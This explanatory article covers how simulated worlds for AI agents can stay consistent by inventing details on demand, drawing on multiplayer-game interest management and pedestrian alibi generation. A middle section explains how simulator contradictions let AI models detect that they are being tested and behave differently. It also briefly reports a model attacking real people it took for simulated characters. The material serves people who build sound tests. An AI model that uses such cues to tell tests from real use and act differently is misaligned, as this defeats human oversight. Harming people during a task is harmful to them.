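# Keeping a simulated world consistent only where its agents can jointly look

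## What does it mean to keep a world consistent only where agents can look?

A simulated world is a computer-generated setting that responds to the actions of whoever is in it, such as a flight simulator or a video game. AI developers now build simulated worlds for AI agents, which are programs based on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks by opening files, sending messages and operating software. Developers use these worlds to train agents and to test them, often to find unwanted behaviour before it occurs in a real workplace.

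Suppose a simulated company has three agents, all AI models that can message one another. A purchasing agent orders goods, a warehouse agent receives and counts them, and a finance agent pays the bills. The suppliers, trucks, bank and human staff can exist only as text that a program sends to the agents. This program, the simulator, produces what the agents observe and determines what their actions change. It may be ordinary code, another AI model, or a mixture of the two.

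The world state is everything that is true in the company at a given moment, whether or not anyone has seen it: the number of steel brackets on shelf 12, the bank balance, the name of the driver stuck in traffic. A view is the part of the world state that one agent has seen so far. The purchasing agent's view includes the supplier's catalogue and its own orders, but not the shelf. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard formal version. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s, a). The agent never sees s directly, so it must choose its next action from the history of what it has done and observed.

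In that approach, the simulator starts with a complete world state and shows each agent part of it. With on-demand generation, a simulator instead keeps no complete state and creates a detail only when an agent's action or question requires it. It then guarantees agreement only on the joint scope, the set of facts that two or more agents can observe or infer. The bracket count is in the joint scope because the warehouse agent counts the stock and the finance agent values it, while the colour of the supplier's carpet is outside it unless more than one agent can find it out.

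The idea is older than language models. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) estimated the computing power needed to simulate human history and argued that the simulation could leave out most of the universe. It would need only enough detail to keep the simulated people from noticing irregularities. It could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and simulate distant stars crudely. When someone was about to look through an electron microscope, the simulator could fill in the detail "on an as-needed basis".

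### Why testers do not build the whole company

A real company would be the most realistic place to observe an agent, but it is often a bad choice. Li and colleagues cite high costs, safety risks, private data, and the inability to rerun a real situation after a mistake. Testers therefore build copies of companies, though good copies are expensive.

For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a small simulated software company by hand, using free, ready-made software for its internal websites. Even so, writing 175 tasks, with their data and checking programs, took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 hours a task. Even then, a language model improvised the simulated colleagues' chat replies from a short profile of each person. Commercial replicas are also expensive. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for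 a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000, which would bring ten such products to about $3 million.

Even a detailed copy is incomplete. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a commercial product that generates a copy of a company, including its business software. Its copy of AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, covers 23 services and supports 868 of the 2,403 operations that Amazon publishes for them. A city is even harder to copy in full, and a working copy of the internet is infeasible.

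Having a language model simulate the environment avoids most of this labour. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, wanted to test agents at jobs such as emergency triage and customs processing, for which no public test environment exists. They gave a language model a set of rules, a list of the tools the agent could use, a starting state and notes on what each part of that state meant, and the model generated the tools' responses. This let them cover 100 kinds of professional task. *Memphis* (2026) first used code to simulate the workers, shops and city that an agent had to deal with. Every round of checks turned up another case the code did not handle, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop. The developers then had a language model simulate the workers, shops and city, and kept 2,043 lines of code for the few things that such a model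 does badly.

Whole worlds usually take a lot of work to build, but a world whose records never change is an important exception. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026) uses a program to generate the complete records of a fictional company, linking its staff, customers, deals, support tickets, calls and documents in one network. Imitations of 66 software products can each display part of that network, so the customer in the sales system is the same customer who complained to support. Adding another company takes little more than a new specification. But the benchmark rejects every request that would change the data, so the purchasing agent could read old orders but never place a new one. The hard part of simulating a company is whatever has to respond to the agent, such as a supplier who haggles or a delivery that goes astray because of an instruction the agent gave on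 Tuesday.

### The procedure

A commitment is a detail that some agent has already seen and that later output must therefore respect. The simulator keeps its commitments in a store, the record of commitments. In outline, the scheme runs like this:

1. An agent asks a question, or takes an action that calls for a response.
2. The simulator checks the record of commitments.
3. If the record holds the value, the simulator returns it. Otherwise the simulator invents a value that fits the record, and returns that.
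4. If another agent could meet the new value, the simulator adds it to the record.

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered 400 steel brackets. On Monday the warehouse agent asks when they will arrive. The record has no arrival time, so the simulator invents one, Thursday at ten, then returns it and records it. On Tuesday the finance agent opens the carrier's website to plan a payment. The simulator finds the entry and shows Thursday at ten again.

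Without a record of the facts already settled, a simulator might well give a different answer when asked the same question again. *Memphis* found that a language model fills the same gap differently each time. In one early trial, the model left the simulated workers unable to look up an address offline, so a batch of 14 finished lamps went undelivered. A simulator that has only the transcript is at a disadvantage because, as *EnvSimBench* (2026) points out, it has to infer the current state from everything that went before. *Memphis* addressed this by settling the facts most likely to matter before each trial and giving them to the model in a file. A simulator can do this and still generate other facts on demand, since the record can start with any number of entries, including none.

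*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working version of the procedure. One language model acts as the environment for another. The environment model has a fixed reference book, compiled from recordings of the real system, on how that kind of environment behaves. It also has a table of what is true in the current session and a memory of earlier turns. For each action the other model takes, it looks up what it needs, then proposes a response and a list of changes to the table. A separate program tries the changes on a copy of the table and commits them only if they break no rule.

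Two details of that design matter for the company. First, the simulator must record an action when it happens, even if the action produces no visible result, because rereading the old responses will not reveal it. When an agent deletes a file, for example, the computer may display nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail. The same goes for an order that the purchasing agent cancels without getting a reply. Second, Long and colleagues treat a missing entry as unknown, never as proof that the thing does not exist. If the warehouse agent asks about a forklift that has never come up, the simulator can say that there is one or that there isn't, but its later responses must agree with that answer.

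A list constrains the simulator more than a single value does. If the finance agent asks for all unpaid invoices and receives four, the simulator has also established that no other invoice was unpaid that morning. A fifth unpaid invoice, dated last month, can't appear later without an explanation.

### Which facts have to agree

The fourth step is difficult because the simulator must determine which values another agent could observe. A contradiction requires two routes to the same fact. If there is only one route, and an agent can take it only once, the simulator can assign any value to that fact.

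The simplest case is a document that two agents can both open. The purchasing agent and the finance agent can both read the purchase order, so both must find 400 brackets on it. Messages extend the need for consistency beyond shared documents. If the warehouse agent tells the finance agent the truck driver's name, and the finance agent then asks the carrier who drove the truck, the two names must match, even though neither agent has opened anything belonging to the other.

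A larger scope includes facts that a single agent can check again later, since an agent with memory acts as two observers at different times. If the warehouse agent counts 400 brackets in the morning, it must count 400 in the afternoon unless something in the world has changed the number. The record therefore has to hold times and causes as well as values. This scope leaves little of the exception in the fourth step. An agent that keeps its transcript can return to nearly anything it has seen, so the safe policy is to record almost every detail shown. The saving then comes from the details nobody ever asks for, which in a company are the great majority.

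The largest scope, and the hard one to keep consistent, covers facts that agents can infer together. Suppose the purchasing agent has read in the supplier's catalogue that a bracket weighs 2 kilograms, the warehouse agent has counted 400 brackets, and the finance agent has the carrier's bill, which gives the weight of the load as 500 kilograms. No two of them have looked at the same document, and no value in the record conflicts with another value under the same name. But if they exchange messages, they can work out that the brackets should weigh 800 kilograms, which contradicts the bill.

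Looking up past entries cannot prevent this, because the simulator had no entry for the load's weight until it invented the carrier's bill. At that point, it would have had to notice that a catalogue and a stock count already fixed the weight. Bostrom saw the same difficulty at a larger scale. He wrote that a simulator can usually leave microscopic detail until later, except where people build devices that use hidden processes to produce results they can verify independently. For example, it might have to simulate a computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements. Companies have similar devices, such as bookkeeping, which combines thousands of small entries into totals that somebody else can check. How much agents can infer from such indirect evidence depends on what they pool and how well they reason.

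Multiplayer games have long used a milder version of this scheme, called interest management, which sends each participant only the relevant updates, though usually from a complete copy of the world. There is much less precedent for AI agents. Li and colleagues consider existing environments poorly suited to several agents at once, and the simulators built by Long and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues each serve a single agent. These simulators provide direct evidence about the agent that looks twice, but only indirect evidence about three agents comparing their observations.

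### What a contradiction does to a test

The most immediate harm is to the task. In one triage case from Hu and colleagues, the agent had to discharge a patient from Exam Room 2 and move another patient into the vacated room. One of the language models they tried as simulator reported two more empty rooms that were not in the specification. The agent sensibly used one of them and failed, because the marking scheme required the vacated room. In another case, the simulator omitted from a staff list the only specialist who could take over an urgent ticket, which made the right choice unavailable. The agent's strategy was sound in both cases, but failures like these count against the agent even though the simulator caused them.

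Consistency alone also doesn't make a test sound. Long and colleagues show a plainly prompted language model, simulating a text game about household chores, accepting a command that the real game would have ignored. The model reported that the object was now in its place, and its later responses agreed with that report. Everything the agent saw was consistent, but the same moves failed in the real game. The record of commitments keeps a world from contradicting itself, but once an unrealistic value is recorded, it is preserved just as a realistic one would be.

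The other harm is that contradictions may lead an AI model to recognize that it is in a test and not in real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, undermines the test because a model that has it may behave differently from one that does not.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two sources of such suspicion. One is the task, since a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would hand it so dramatic a decision. The other is the environment, meaning how simulated users behave and how simulated tools respond. Shifting delivery dates and impossible freight bills belong to the environment, so the tester can at least fix them. They also arise naturally from the way many tests now run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement,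 in which an auditor model constructs the scenario turn by turn and writes the response to each tool the tested model uses. Souly and colleagues observed that, without enough guidance, the auditor can supply suspiciously convenient tools and responses that look obviously fake. Some models voice suspicion in about a fifth of such audits, according to earlier work that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite.

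Testers do have one remedy that Bostrom gave his imagined simulators, who could go back a few seconds and run the scene again. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point when the tested model becomes suspicious. This is clumsier with three agents who message one another, because the tester has to take all three back to the same moment, or an agent left out will still remember the old delivery date.

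A contradiction is evidence that the surroundings are simulated, which is a separate question from whether a test is in progress. A model can be right about one and wrong about the other. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a case from July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The test was real, but the model was attacking real people and treated them as simulated characters in the exercise.

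## How do multiplayer games decide what each participant must be told?

Long before anyone simulated a company for AI agents, game designers had to work out which participants need to agree about what, because network capacity was scarce. In a networked game, each player's computer keeps a copy of whatever part of the world it has to draw. When one player opens a door, every copy that includes the door has to change. Working out which copies those are is called interest management.

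The simplest policy is to send everything to everyone. If n players each announce a move to all the others, one round of moves takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 90 for ten players and 9,900 for a hundred. Doubling the number of players roughly quadruples the traffic. In real-time strategy games, where each player commands an army, uploads average 2 to 8 kilobytes a second with 8 players and can easily pass 1 megabyte a second with 100, according to *Area of Simulation* (Shen, Iosup and colleagues, 2015). Early large-scale simulations also sent everything to everyone. Their objects broadcast messages even to report that they were standing still, according to the survey *Interest Management in Large-Scale Virtual Environments*.

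Broadcasting doesn't guarantee agreement either, because messages take time to arrive. In *On Consistency and Network Latency in Distributed Interactive Applications*, Delaney, Ward and McLoone (2006) conclude that a changing world can never show all its participants the same thing at the same instant. A designer can only choose how much disagreement to accept and where to accept it.

### Who is near whom

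An early and influential approach used distance. *A Spatial Model of Interaction in Large Virtual Environments* (Benford and Fahlén, 1993) surrounds every object with an aura, a region that bounds its presence in one medium, such as sound or vision. Two objects can interact in that medium once their auras collide. A person's visual aura may be larger than their audio aura, so that others see them coming before hearing them.

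Two further regions then determine how much each object notices of the other. An object's focus is where it directs its attention, and its nimbus is where it directs its presence. For objects A and B in medium M, the rule is

awareness of B by A = f(A's focus on B in M, B's nimbus on A in M),

where the designer chooses the function f. In a text chat, for example, A receives B's messages if B is inside A's focus and A is inside B's nimbus. If only one of these holds, A learns that B is speaking nearby but not what B wrote. Awareness can also run mostly one way. A speaker who steps onto a virtual podium gets a nimbus that fills the hall, while the listeners' own regions stay the same size.

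Most games use a crude method based on a circle of fixed radius around the player's character, called the area of interest. The server, the central computer that runs the game, sends the player updates about whatever lies inside the circle. To do this, it has to measure the distance from every player to every object, which Boulanger, Kienzle and Verbrugge (2006) point out scales badly in *Comparing Interest Management Algorithms for Massively Multiplayer Games*. Dividing the map into square tiles takes less computation. Each player subscribes to the square the character stands in and the eight around it. If the squares are as wide as the radius r, the player receives updates from an area of 9r² instead of πr², nearly three times as much. Hexagonal tiles fit a circle more closely.

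Simulators that separate teams have built need a common way to express such interests. The High Level Architecture, a standard with its roots in US military simulation, provides one. Marzolla and D'Angelo (2019), in *Parallel Data Distribution Management on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors*, explain it with a road junction. A traffic light has an update region, the area in which its changes matter. A car has an update region as well, plus a subscription region, the area it wants to hear about. The subscription region stretches forwards, since the car can ignore what happens behind it. A shared service compares the rectangles and forwards an update wherever an update region overlaps a subscription region. On a single axis, ranges x and y overlap exactly when each begins before the other ends:

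x.low < y.high and y.low < x.high.

Two rectangles overlap when their ranges overlap on every axis. With n subscription regions and m update regions, there can be up to n × m overlaps to report, although in practice there are far fewer. The axes don't have to be spatial. In the simulated company, one axis could be the account number and another the delivery date, so the finance agent could subscribe to a block of accounts for one month.

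The standard is still in use. *HLA 4 Approved by IEEE* (Rowe, 2025) announced a new edition, IEEE 1516-2025, which supersedes the one published by the engineering association IEEE (2010).

### What walls are worth

A circular area of interest includes an enemy two metres away behind a solid brick wall, even though the player doesn't need updates about that enemy. Visibility-based methods therefore send updates only about what a player could see. One early system, RING, divided its world into rectangular regions and worked out in advance which regions were visible from each one.

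Boulanger and colleagues measured how much this saves. They had 28 people play a team game in Mammoth, a research game from McGill University, on a map 30 units square where a character was 0.1 units across. They recorded the players' movements and replayed them under eight methods, with programs standing in for the players. Three methods used only distance: the plain circle, squares and hexagons. The other five also accounted for obstacles. The most exact of these, ray visibility, draws a straight line from the player to each object and sends the update only if no obstacle crosses the line. The remaining four divide the open ground into triangles that fit around the walls and use the triangles to estimate what the player can see or reach.

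Accounting for obstacles cut the number of updates by up to a factor of six. Squares did worst, with more than twice as many updates as ray visibility even at the smallest radius. Hexagons needed 17% more updates than the plain circle. The best compromise counted triangles within a certain walking distance of the player. It sent about twice as many updates as ray visibility but needed only a third to a sixth of the computation, and most of the extra updates were about things the player was likely to meet soon.

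The factor of six is a best case, and it depends on the buildings. Boulanger and colleagues also tested the methods on characters that moved at random. When most of the characters started indoors, precomputed visibility filtered out 40% more messages than hexagons did. The advantage was 6% when they all started outdoors, and 12% with human players. The methods ranked similarly in all three cases, which suggests that random movement can reasonably substitute for human players if the starting positions are realistic. However, a test with 28 players on a thinly populated map is small compared with games that hold thousands.

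### Accepting some disagreement

A designer can also reduce traffic by letting some updates arrive late or be less precise. Shen and colleagues did this for strategy games, where a single circle poorly represents what a player is attending to. In 5,796 recorded StarCraft II matches, they found that most players had two to six areas of high interest and often jumped between them.

Strategy games traditionally send every command to every player's computer instead of using areas of interest. Each computer calculates the whole world from those commands, in step with the others. This keeps the copies consistent, but the work grows with the world, and StarCraft allows only 16 players in a match. Shen and colleagues' "area of simulation" applies this method only to the parts of the map a player cares about most. The player's computer receives updates that may be less frequent or less precise for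 other places the player's units can see, and nothing for the rest of the map. Several servers share the map, and neighbouring servers exchange the state of a strip along their border. The strip is wider than the longest range of any event, so a shot fired across the border takes effect on the other side.

In simulations with 50 units per player, this used at least 30% less bandwidth than any of four alternatives. A working prototype ran with up to 100 players and 5,000 units. The method introduced some disagreement about where units were, which Shen and colleagues measured by giving the same commands to an undivided world and comparing each unit's final position. At least half of the units showed no difference. Under one pattern of movement, 99.5% were within about 8 tiles of the correct position, and errors of that size disappeared in roughly a quarter of a second. Units crossed borders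 more often when map sections were smaller, and cutting the sections from 256 tiles square to 64 raised the 99.5% error bound from about 5 tiles to 20. Shen and colleagues also switched off collisions between units, so the servers never had to agree on which units had collided. For an event that must not go wrong, such as a trade between players on different servers, they suggest a slower procedure that makes the servers agree before either one acts.

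Vector-field consistency replaces the sharp edge of the area of interest with a series of zones. Santos, Veiga and Ferreira (2007), in *Vector-Field Consistency for Ad-hoc Gaming*, centre the zones on a point such as the player's character, and the guarantees weaken from one zone to the next. Each zone has a vector

κ = [θ, σ, ν].

Here θ is the longest time in seconds that a player's copy of an object may go without a refresh, σ is the number of updates it may miss, and ν is the percentage by which it may differ from the original. With κ = [0.1, 6, 20], the server must refresh the copy as soon as it has gone 0.1 seconds without a refresh, missed 6 updates, or differed from the original by 20%. A version of Pac-Man for mobile phones applied the strictest limits to the room the player was in, looser limits to the adjacent rooms, and the loosest to the rest of the maze.

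In *Unifying divergence bounding and locality awareness in replicated systems with vector-field consistency* (2010), Veiga, Negrão and colleagues added the scheme to an existing shooting game and ran it with 48 computer-controlled players. The server's outgoing traffic fell by about half. A player might learn of a distant gunfight late and see fewer shots than were fired, but would still know that someone was fighting there. Incoming traffic stayed the same, because the server still had to receive every move before it could decide which other players to send it to.

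### Where position misleads

All these schemes assume that what matters to a player is nearby or visible. This assumption can fail at the edge of the player's area of interest. *VFC Large-Scale* describes an object that enters the area and seems to appear from nowhere. An object that leaves causes a worse problem, because its updates stop and the player's computer may keep treating it as present at its last known position. Games compensate by making the area larger than necessary, which loses part of the reduction in updates.

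Crowds are a problem even when the edges of players' areas are right. Players gather in cities and around battles, and if 200 characters stand in one square, each is in everyone else's area. One round of moves then takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 messages, as if there were no filter. The usual remedy is to send poorer information. Shen and colleagues tried updating a tenth of the units at every step and the others at every fortieth, which cut the servers' uploads by 15% to 30%. In a simulated company, a chat channel that every employee reads creates the same problem, because each post immediately concerns all of them.

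Position is also a poor guide when an event has effects far from where it happens. *Towards an Interest Management Scheme for Peer-based Virtual Environments* (Heger, Schiele and colleagues, 2009) proposed giving each event its own "area of effect", with a shape, a lifetime and a priority. A character who teleports affects two separate points, the origin and the destination. A very fast movement affects a line, and rain clouds affect a district that shifts with the wind. The system tells a player about an event if its area of effect overlaps the player's area of interest. It needs to announce the clouds only once, because each computer can then calculate where the wind takes them. In a dense crowd the system could drop low-priority events such as rain, but Heger and colleagues had not yet built that part and gave no measurements of the scheme.

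A simulated company has many events like these. When the purchasing agent cancels an order on the purchasing system's screen, the cancellation also empties a slot at the loading dock and changes next month's cash forecast. A simulator that checked only who had that screen open would miss both effects.

### Valorant's fog of war

Games withhold information to make cheating harder as well as to save traffic. In Valorant, a shooting game that Riot Games released in 2020, ten players fight among walls and corners. If a player's computer holds the position of an enemy behind a wall, a cheating program called a wallhack can read the position and display it. Chamberlain (2020), who led the game's anti-cheat work, describes a system called Fog of War, in which the server doesn't send an enemy's position until the player is about to need it.

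Timing was the hard part. Chamberlain's prototype drew a line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of each enemy and revealed the enemy if nothing blocked the line. At a corner, however, a shoulder comes into view before the centre of the body does, so enemies appeared suddenly and too late. This delay would have made extreme a problem that shooting games already have, called peeker's advantage, which deWet and Straily, two of Valorant's technical leads, list among the genre's common problems. A player who steps round a corner sees a waiting opponent slightly before the opponent sees the player, because information about the player's movement takes time to cross the network.

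Chamberlain next drew ten lines, eight of them to the corners of a box around the enemy. This still missed places where only a small part of the body showed, and it would have required thousands of checks at every update. A better fix was to extend the box in the enemy's direction of travel by the distance the enemy would cover in a look-ahead time longer than the expected network delay. With a look-ahead of 0.2 seconds, the box around an enemy running at 5 metres a second extends by one metre, and the player receives the enemy's position just before the enemy comes into view.

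The final version kept the look-ahead but replaced the lines with a table. A program divides the map into small blocks ahead of time and records which blocks are visible from which others. The table counts two blocks as mutually visible if any part of one is visible from any part of the other, so its errors tend to reveal too much. The system's share of the server's time fell from 50% in the first prototype to less than 2%. A cheater still gets a brief warning before an enemy appears, but revealing enemies late would have spoiled the game for honest players.

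Withholding information also caused errors unrelated to position. If a hidden enemy began to defuse the bomb, the server didn't send the event that started the animation. A player who then came round the corner saw the enemy in the right place but in the default pose, and shots at the visible body didn't register properly. The server kept sending the position until the player's copy caught up, but it had sent the message that set the pose only once, to other players. Riot's engineers built a standard mechanism that restarts such an effect when the character comes into view and fast-forwards it to the right moment. Long and colleagues' simulator records actions that have no visible result as a similar precaution.

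Even a system designed to hide information can leak it in ways nobody is checking for. Chamberlain's monitoring showed that the server was revealing one character, Jett, far more often than it should. One of Jett's abilities had left a sound looping endlessly, and the server kept treating Jett as relevant because of it, even though no player could hear the sound.

### Filtering a world and inventing one

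Riot's engineers could repair the pose because the server had a record of what the enemy was doing. Like most game servers, and now some AI-generated multiplayer worlds, it holds an authoritative state, a single complete copy of the world that supplies every view. If an object's true state at time t is s(t), a player whose updates arrive with delay d sees s(t − d). Two players with different delays may see a truck in different places, but the truck was in each of those places at some point. Veiga and colleagues likewise describe their copies as able to lag but never to diverge.

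A lagging view can still look wrong for a moment. If the update about the sword arrives after the update about the character who picked it up, a player may see the sword both on the ground and in the character's hand. The server records where the sword is, so the sword's update corrects this when it arrives.

On-demand generation has no s(t). If the simulator fails to check its record and gives the warehouse agent one delivery date and the finance agent another, neither date is outdated, because no delivery date existed until the simulator wrote one. Sending the agents an update resolves the contradiction only if the simulator picks one date and finds a reason for the other, such as a carrier who rescheduled.

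Some games come closer to this. Where several computers each calculate part of the world, there may be no single complete copy. Delaney and colleagues call it divergence when participants end up with different final states, and the participants' actions may then drive those states further apart. But even those computers work from the same rules and mostly the same commands, and there is a right answer to compare them with, which Shen and colleagues found by running the undivided world. A tester can't do the same for a company whose details nobody has worked out.

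Filtering also requires a system to have the information it hides. Valorant's server can determine that nobody sees an enemy only because it has the enemy's position, and the High Level Architecture can compare only regions that simulators have already declared. An on-demand simulator has to decide who else could encounter a fact when it invents that fact. This is another reason to record nearly everything it shows, since erring toward including too much, as Chamberlain's table does, takes only a little extra storage.

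Interest management reduces how much of a world has to be sent, but somebody still has to create that world and keep it running, as the unchanged incoming traffic in Veiga and colleagues' test shows. On-demand generation, by contrast, reduces how much has to be created.

The authoritative state also keeps players' accounts consistent with one another, with little extra work from the designers. Two Valorant teammates can describe over voice chat what each has seen, and apart from small delays their accounts will be compatible, since both come from the same match. Riot doesn't have to check every combination of things that players might tell one another. The three agents in the company have no such assurance when they compare the catalogue, the shelf count and the freight bill.

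## How can a detail be invented late without contradicting what was seen?

When the record of commitments doesn't contain the answer to an agent's question, the simulator has to invent one. Its invented answers must be realistic when taken together, as well as free of contradictions. Suppose that one truck in ten runs late in real companies, but the simulator makes every truck punctual. The delivery notes are consistent with each other, but 50 punctual trucks in a row would happen only about once in 200 tries, and an agent that reads all the notes together may well find this odd.

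Designers of open-world games had the same problem with crowds. The player can wander freely through a city, but a console has too little memory and processing power to simulate everyone who lives there. Games therefore delete the pedestrians the player can't see, create a set number when the player comes back, and have them turn at random at each junction. Sunshine-Hill and Badler (2010), in *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation*, describe how this goes wrong. A street may be busy whenever the player arrives and then empty for no apparent reason. If the designers fix that by having a new pedestrian walk in each time one leaves, a small area may always hold exactly three people. A player who follows one pedestrian for a while also discovers that the person has no destination.

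Sunshine-Hill and Badler have the designers write rules for the whole city, but the game never simulates all of it. Instead, it runs a simulation they derive from those rules, which covers only the player's surroundings and takes much less computation but should look the same to the player.

### A street full of strangers

In the example city, each building has a type, such as house, office or restaurant. A pedestrian stays inside for a random time and then picks a goal, with probabilities that depend on the type of building. Pedestrians going home always return to the same house, those buying groceries go to the nearest shop, and a courier may go to any office. Some trips are one-way and others are round trips. Everyone takes the shortest route.

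These rules determine how often a resident is on a given street. For a trip from building i to building j, the chance is

P(i, j, street) = P(i, j) × s × (time spent on the street ÷ time for the whole trip).

Here P(i, j) is the chance that a resident is on the way from i to j at a given moment, and s is 1 if the street lies on the shortest route and 0 if it doesn't. If one resident in 1,000 is walking from a certain office to a certain restaurant, and one minute of that ten-minute walk is on Mill Street, this trip alone puts one resident in 10,000 on Mill Street. Adding up the chances for all possible trips gives p, the chance that a resident is on the street.

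When Mill Street comes into view, the program draws the number of people on it from a binomial distribution, in which each of the n residents who are out of sight independently has probability p of being there. The average is n × p, but a street that averages three people is empty about 5% of the time and has six or more people about 8% of the time. After that, newcomers step out of doorways or arrive from unseen streets at random intervals. The program doesn't invent arrivals from streets already in view, because the pedestrians there already exist and will walk across.

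A pedestrian created like this has a place and a direction but no destination. The program can also delete pedestrians after the player looks away, but Sunshine-Hill and Badler keep everyone on a street at least until they would all have left, since a player who turned back sooner would notice that the people had changed. To save computation, the program can freeze the street and move everyone forward in one jump if the player returns.

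### Giving a pedestrian somewhere to go

A pedestrian needs only a direction until the player follows them, talks to them or blocks their way. The program then invents an alibi, which is a destination and any other background the pedestrian now needs, and the player can't tell that it wasn't true all along.

Each alibi must be an "independent, fair sample" from the distribution of possible alibis, given everything the player has already observed about the pedestrian. So the program has to work out how probable each alibi is given those observations, then pick one at random with exactly those probabilities.

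In Sunshine-Hill and Badler's city, everyone takes the shortest route, so a turn either fits a destination or rules it out. Suppose instead that people sometimes take detours, and that a pedestrian at a junction could be going to a house, a restaurant or a grocery store. The prior is the chance of each destination before anyone has seen which way the pedestrian turns. The player then sees a left turn. Multiplying each prior by the chance of a left turn on the way to that destination gives a weight. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.46, gives the posterior, the chance of each destination after the turn.

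| Destination | Prior | Chance of a left turn | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Restaurant | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Grocery store | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The program should now send the pedestrian to the house with probability 0.22 and to each of the others with probability 0.39.

If the program always picks the likeliest destination, each pedestrian's behaviour is believable on its own, but the pattern across many pedestrians is wrong. After a left turn, the restaurant and the grocery store tie, and the program picks the restaurant if it breaks ties that way. After a right turn, the weights are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.02, and it picks the house. Nobody who turns left then goes to the house, although a player who followed 20 such people should have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one do so. The grocery store also has no customers,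 which a player could discover by standing outside it.

Fair draws avoid this. Of all pedestrians, 46% turn left, and 22% of those go to the house. The other 54% turn right, and 74% of those go there. In total, half of all pedestrians go to the house, as the designers' rules require.

The same mistake makes the trucks always arrive on time. Any one truck will most likely be on time, so a simulator that always picks the most likely answer never produces a late truck. A language model that leans towards typical answers would tend to produce too few late trucks, even if each answer were sensible on its own.

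### A second watcher

Now suppose a second player saw the start of the walk, when the pedestrian came out of a different grocery store. Few people go straight from one grocery store to another. Say that walks to the house begin at that store 30% of the time, walks to the restaurant 10% of the time, and walks to the grocery store 1% of the time. If the start and the turn are unrelated once the destination is fixed, the program can multiply all three numbers:

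chance of a destination, given both observations ∝ prior × chance of the left turn × chance of that start.

The weights become 0.030, 0.018 and 0.0018, which give posteriors of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The house is now the most likely destination, though it was the least likely given the turn alone.

A program that used only the first player's observation would send such people to another grocery store 39% of the time, instead of about 4%. Each case would be possible on its own, but players who compared their observations of a few dozen pedestrians would find far too many people visiting one grocery store after another.

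Drawing separately for each player would be much worse. Given only the start of the walk, the posteriors are about 0.82, 0.16 and 0.01. Two separate draws, one from these figures and one from the figures for the left turn, would pick different destinations about three times in four. The program therefore has to make one draw based on everything that anyone has seen, and record the result as a commitment. Likewise, in the company, if the warehouse agent asks when the brackets will arrive, the simulator has to take into account the carrier's message, even though only the finance agent has read it.

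### How the program makes the draw

Dividing by the total is easy with three destinations. But a city with 400 buildings has 160,000 origin-destination pairs, and a table giving the probability of every pair for each of 1,200 stretches of street would have 192 million entries. Sunshine-Hill and Badler avoid the table by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw from a distribution when it is easy to compare two possibilities but hard to add up all of them.

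The program starts with some origin and destination and proposes a change to nearby buildings. If the new pair explains the observed route better, the program adopts it. Otherwise, the program adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new pair's weight to the old one's. (The full algorithm also corrects for some buildings being proposed more often than others.) In the three-destination example, a program that is at the restaurant and proposes the house would switch with probability 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. In the other direction it would always switch. After enough rounds, the chance that the program is at any given destination settles at the posterior, without the program ever having to calculate the 0.46.

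The program samples a pedestrian's origin as well as the destination, because a pedestrian on a round trip will later walk back to the origin. Since the program has to stop after some number of rounds, the sample is only approximately fair. Sunshine-Hill and Badler found 500 rounds satisfactory when the proposals for each building came from a list of its 50 nearest neighbours.

### Twenty thousand pedestrians

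The test city had about 400 destinations and 20,000 pedestrians, about 80% of whom were indoors at any time. The computer was roughly as powerful as a 2010 game console. Apart from the map, the stored data took up about 52 kilobytes. Populating a newly visible area took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Generating each alibi took about 9 milliseconds, mostly for finding routes, and the program could spread that work over hundreds of frames.

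Sunshine-Hill and Badler conclude that a player would have to analyse the behaviour of hundreds or thousands of pedestrians to tell the version that saves computation from the full one. They base this on how closely the program's draws matched the exact probabilities, not on showing people both versions. They add, surely correctly, that players don't usually do such analyses.

An AI agent may notice statistical errors that a player would miss. Suppose the true share of some outcome is 22% and the simulator produces it 20% of the time. It takes about 1,700 cases for that gap to be twice the usual random error. No player will follow 1,700 pedestrians, but a finance agent that can export a year of delivery records may have that many rows in one file and can count them with a line of code. For certain mathematical objects, there are proofs that answers generated late pass even this kind of scrutiny.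 Sunshine-Hill and Badler's approximation has no such proof, although more rounds would make it more accurate.

The method also needs rules to sample from. The designers decided how often people go to restaurants, so the program has a correct answer to match. Nobody has written such rules for most of what a company contains. A tester could estimate some of them, such as how often trucks are late, from real records. For the rest, a simulator built on a language model relies on whatever frequencies the model has learned, and the tester can't easily check those.

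The simulator must also account for details that depend on one another. Residents of the example city choose their goals independently, so it can draw each goal separately. But a snowstorm that delays one truck will delay the others on the same road. If the simulator draws each delay separately, it can get the yearly share of late trucks right but still spread them evenly through the year, with no bad weeks. It would have to draw the snowstorm first, record it, and then draw each truck's delay given the snow. Sunshine-Hill and Badler faced a similar problem with congestion. How long people take to walk down a street depends on how crowded it is, and vice versa, so the program has to calculate both together by repeated approximation, though in some contrived cases there may be no solution.

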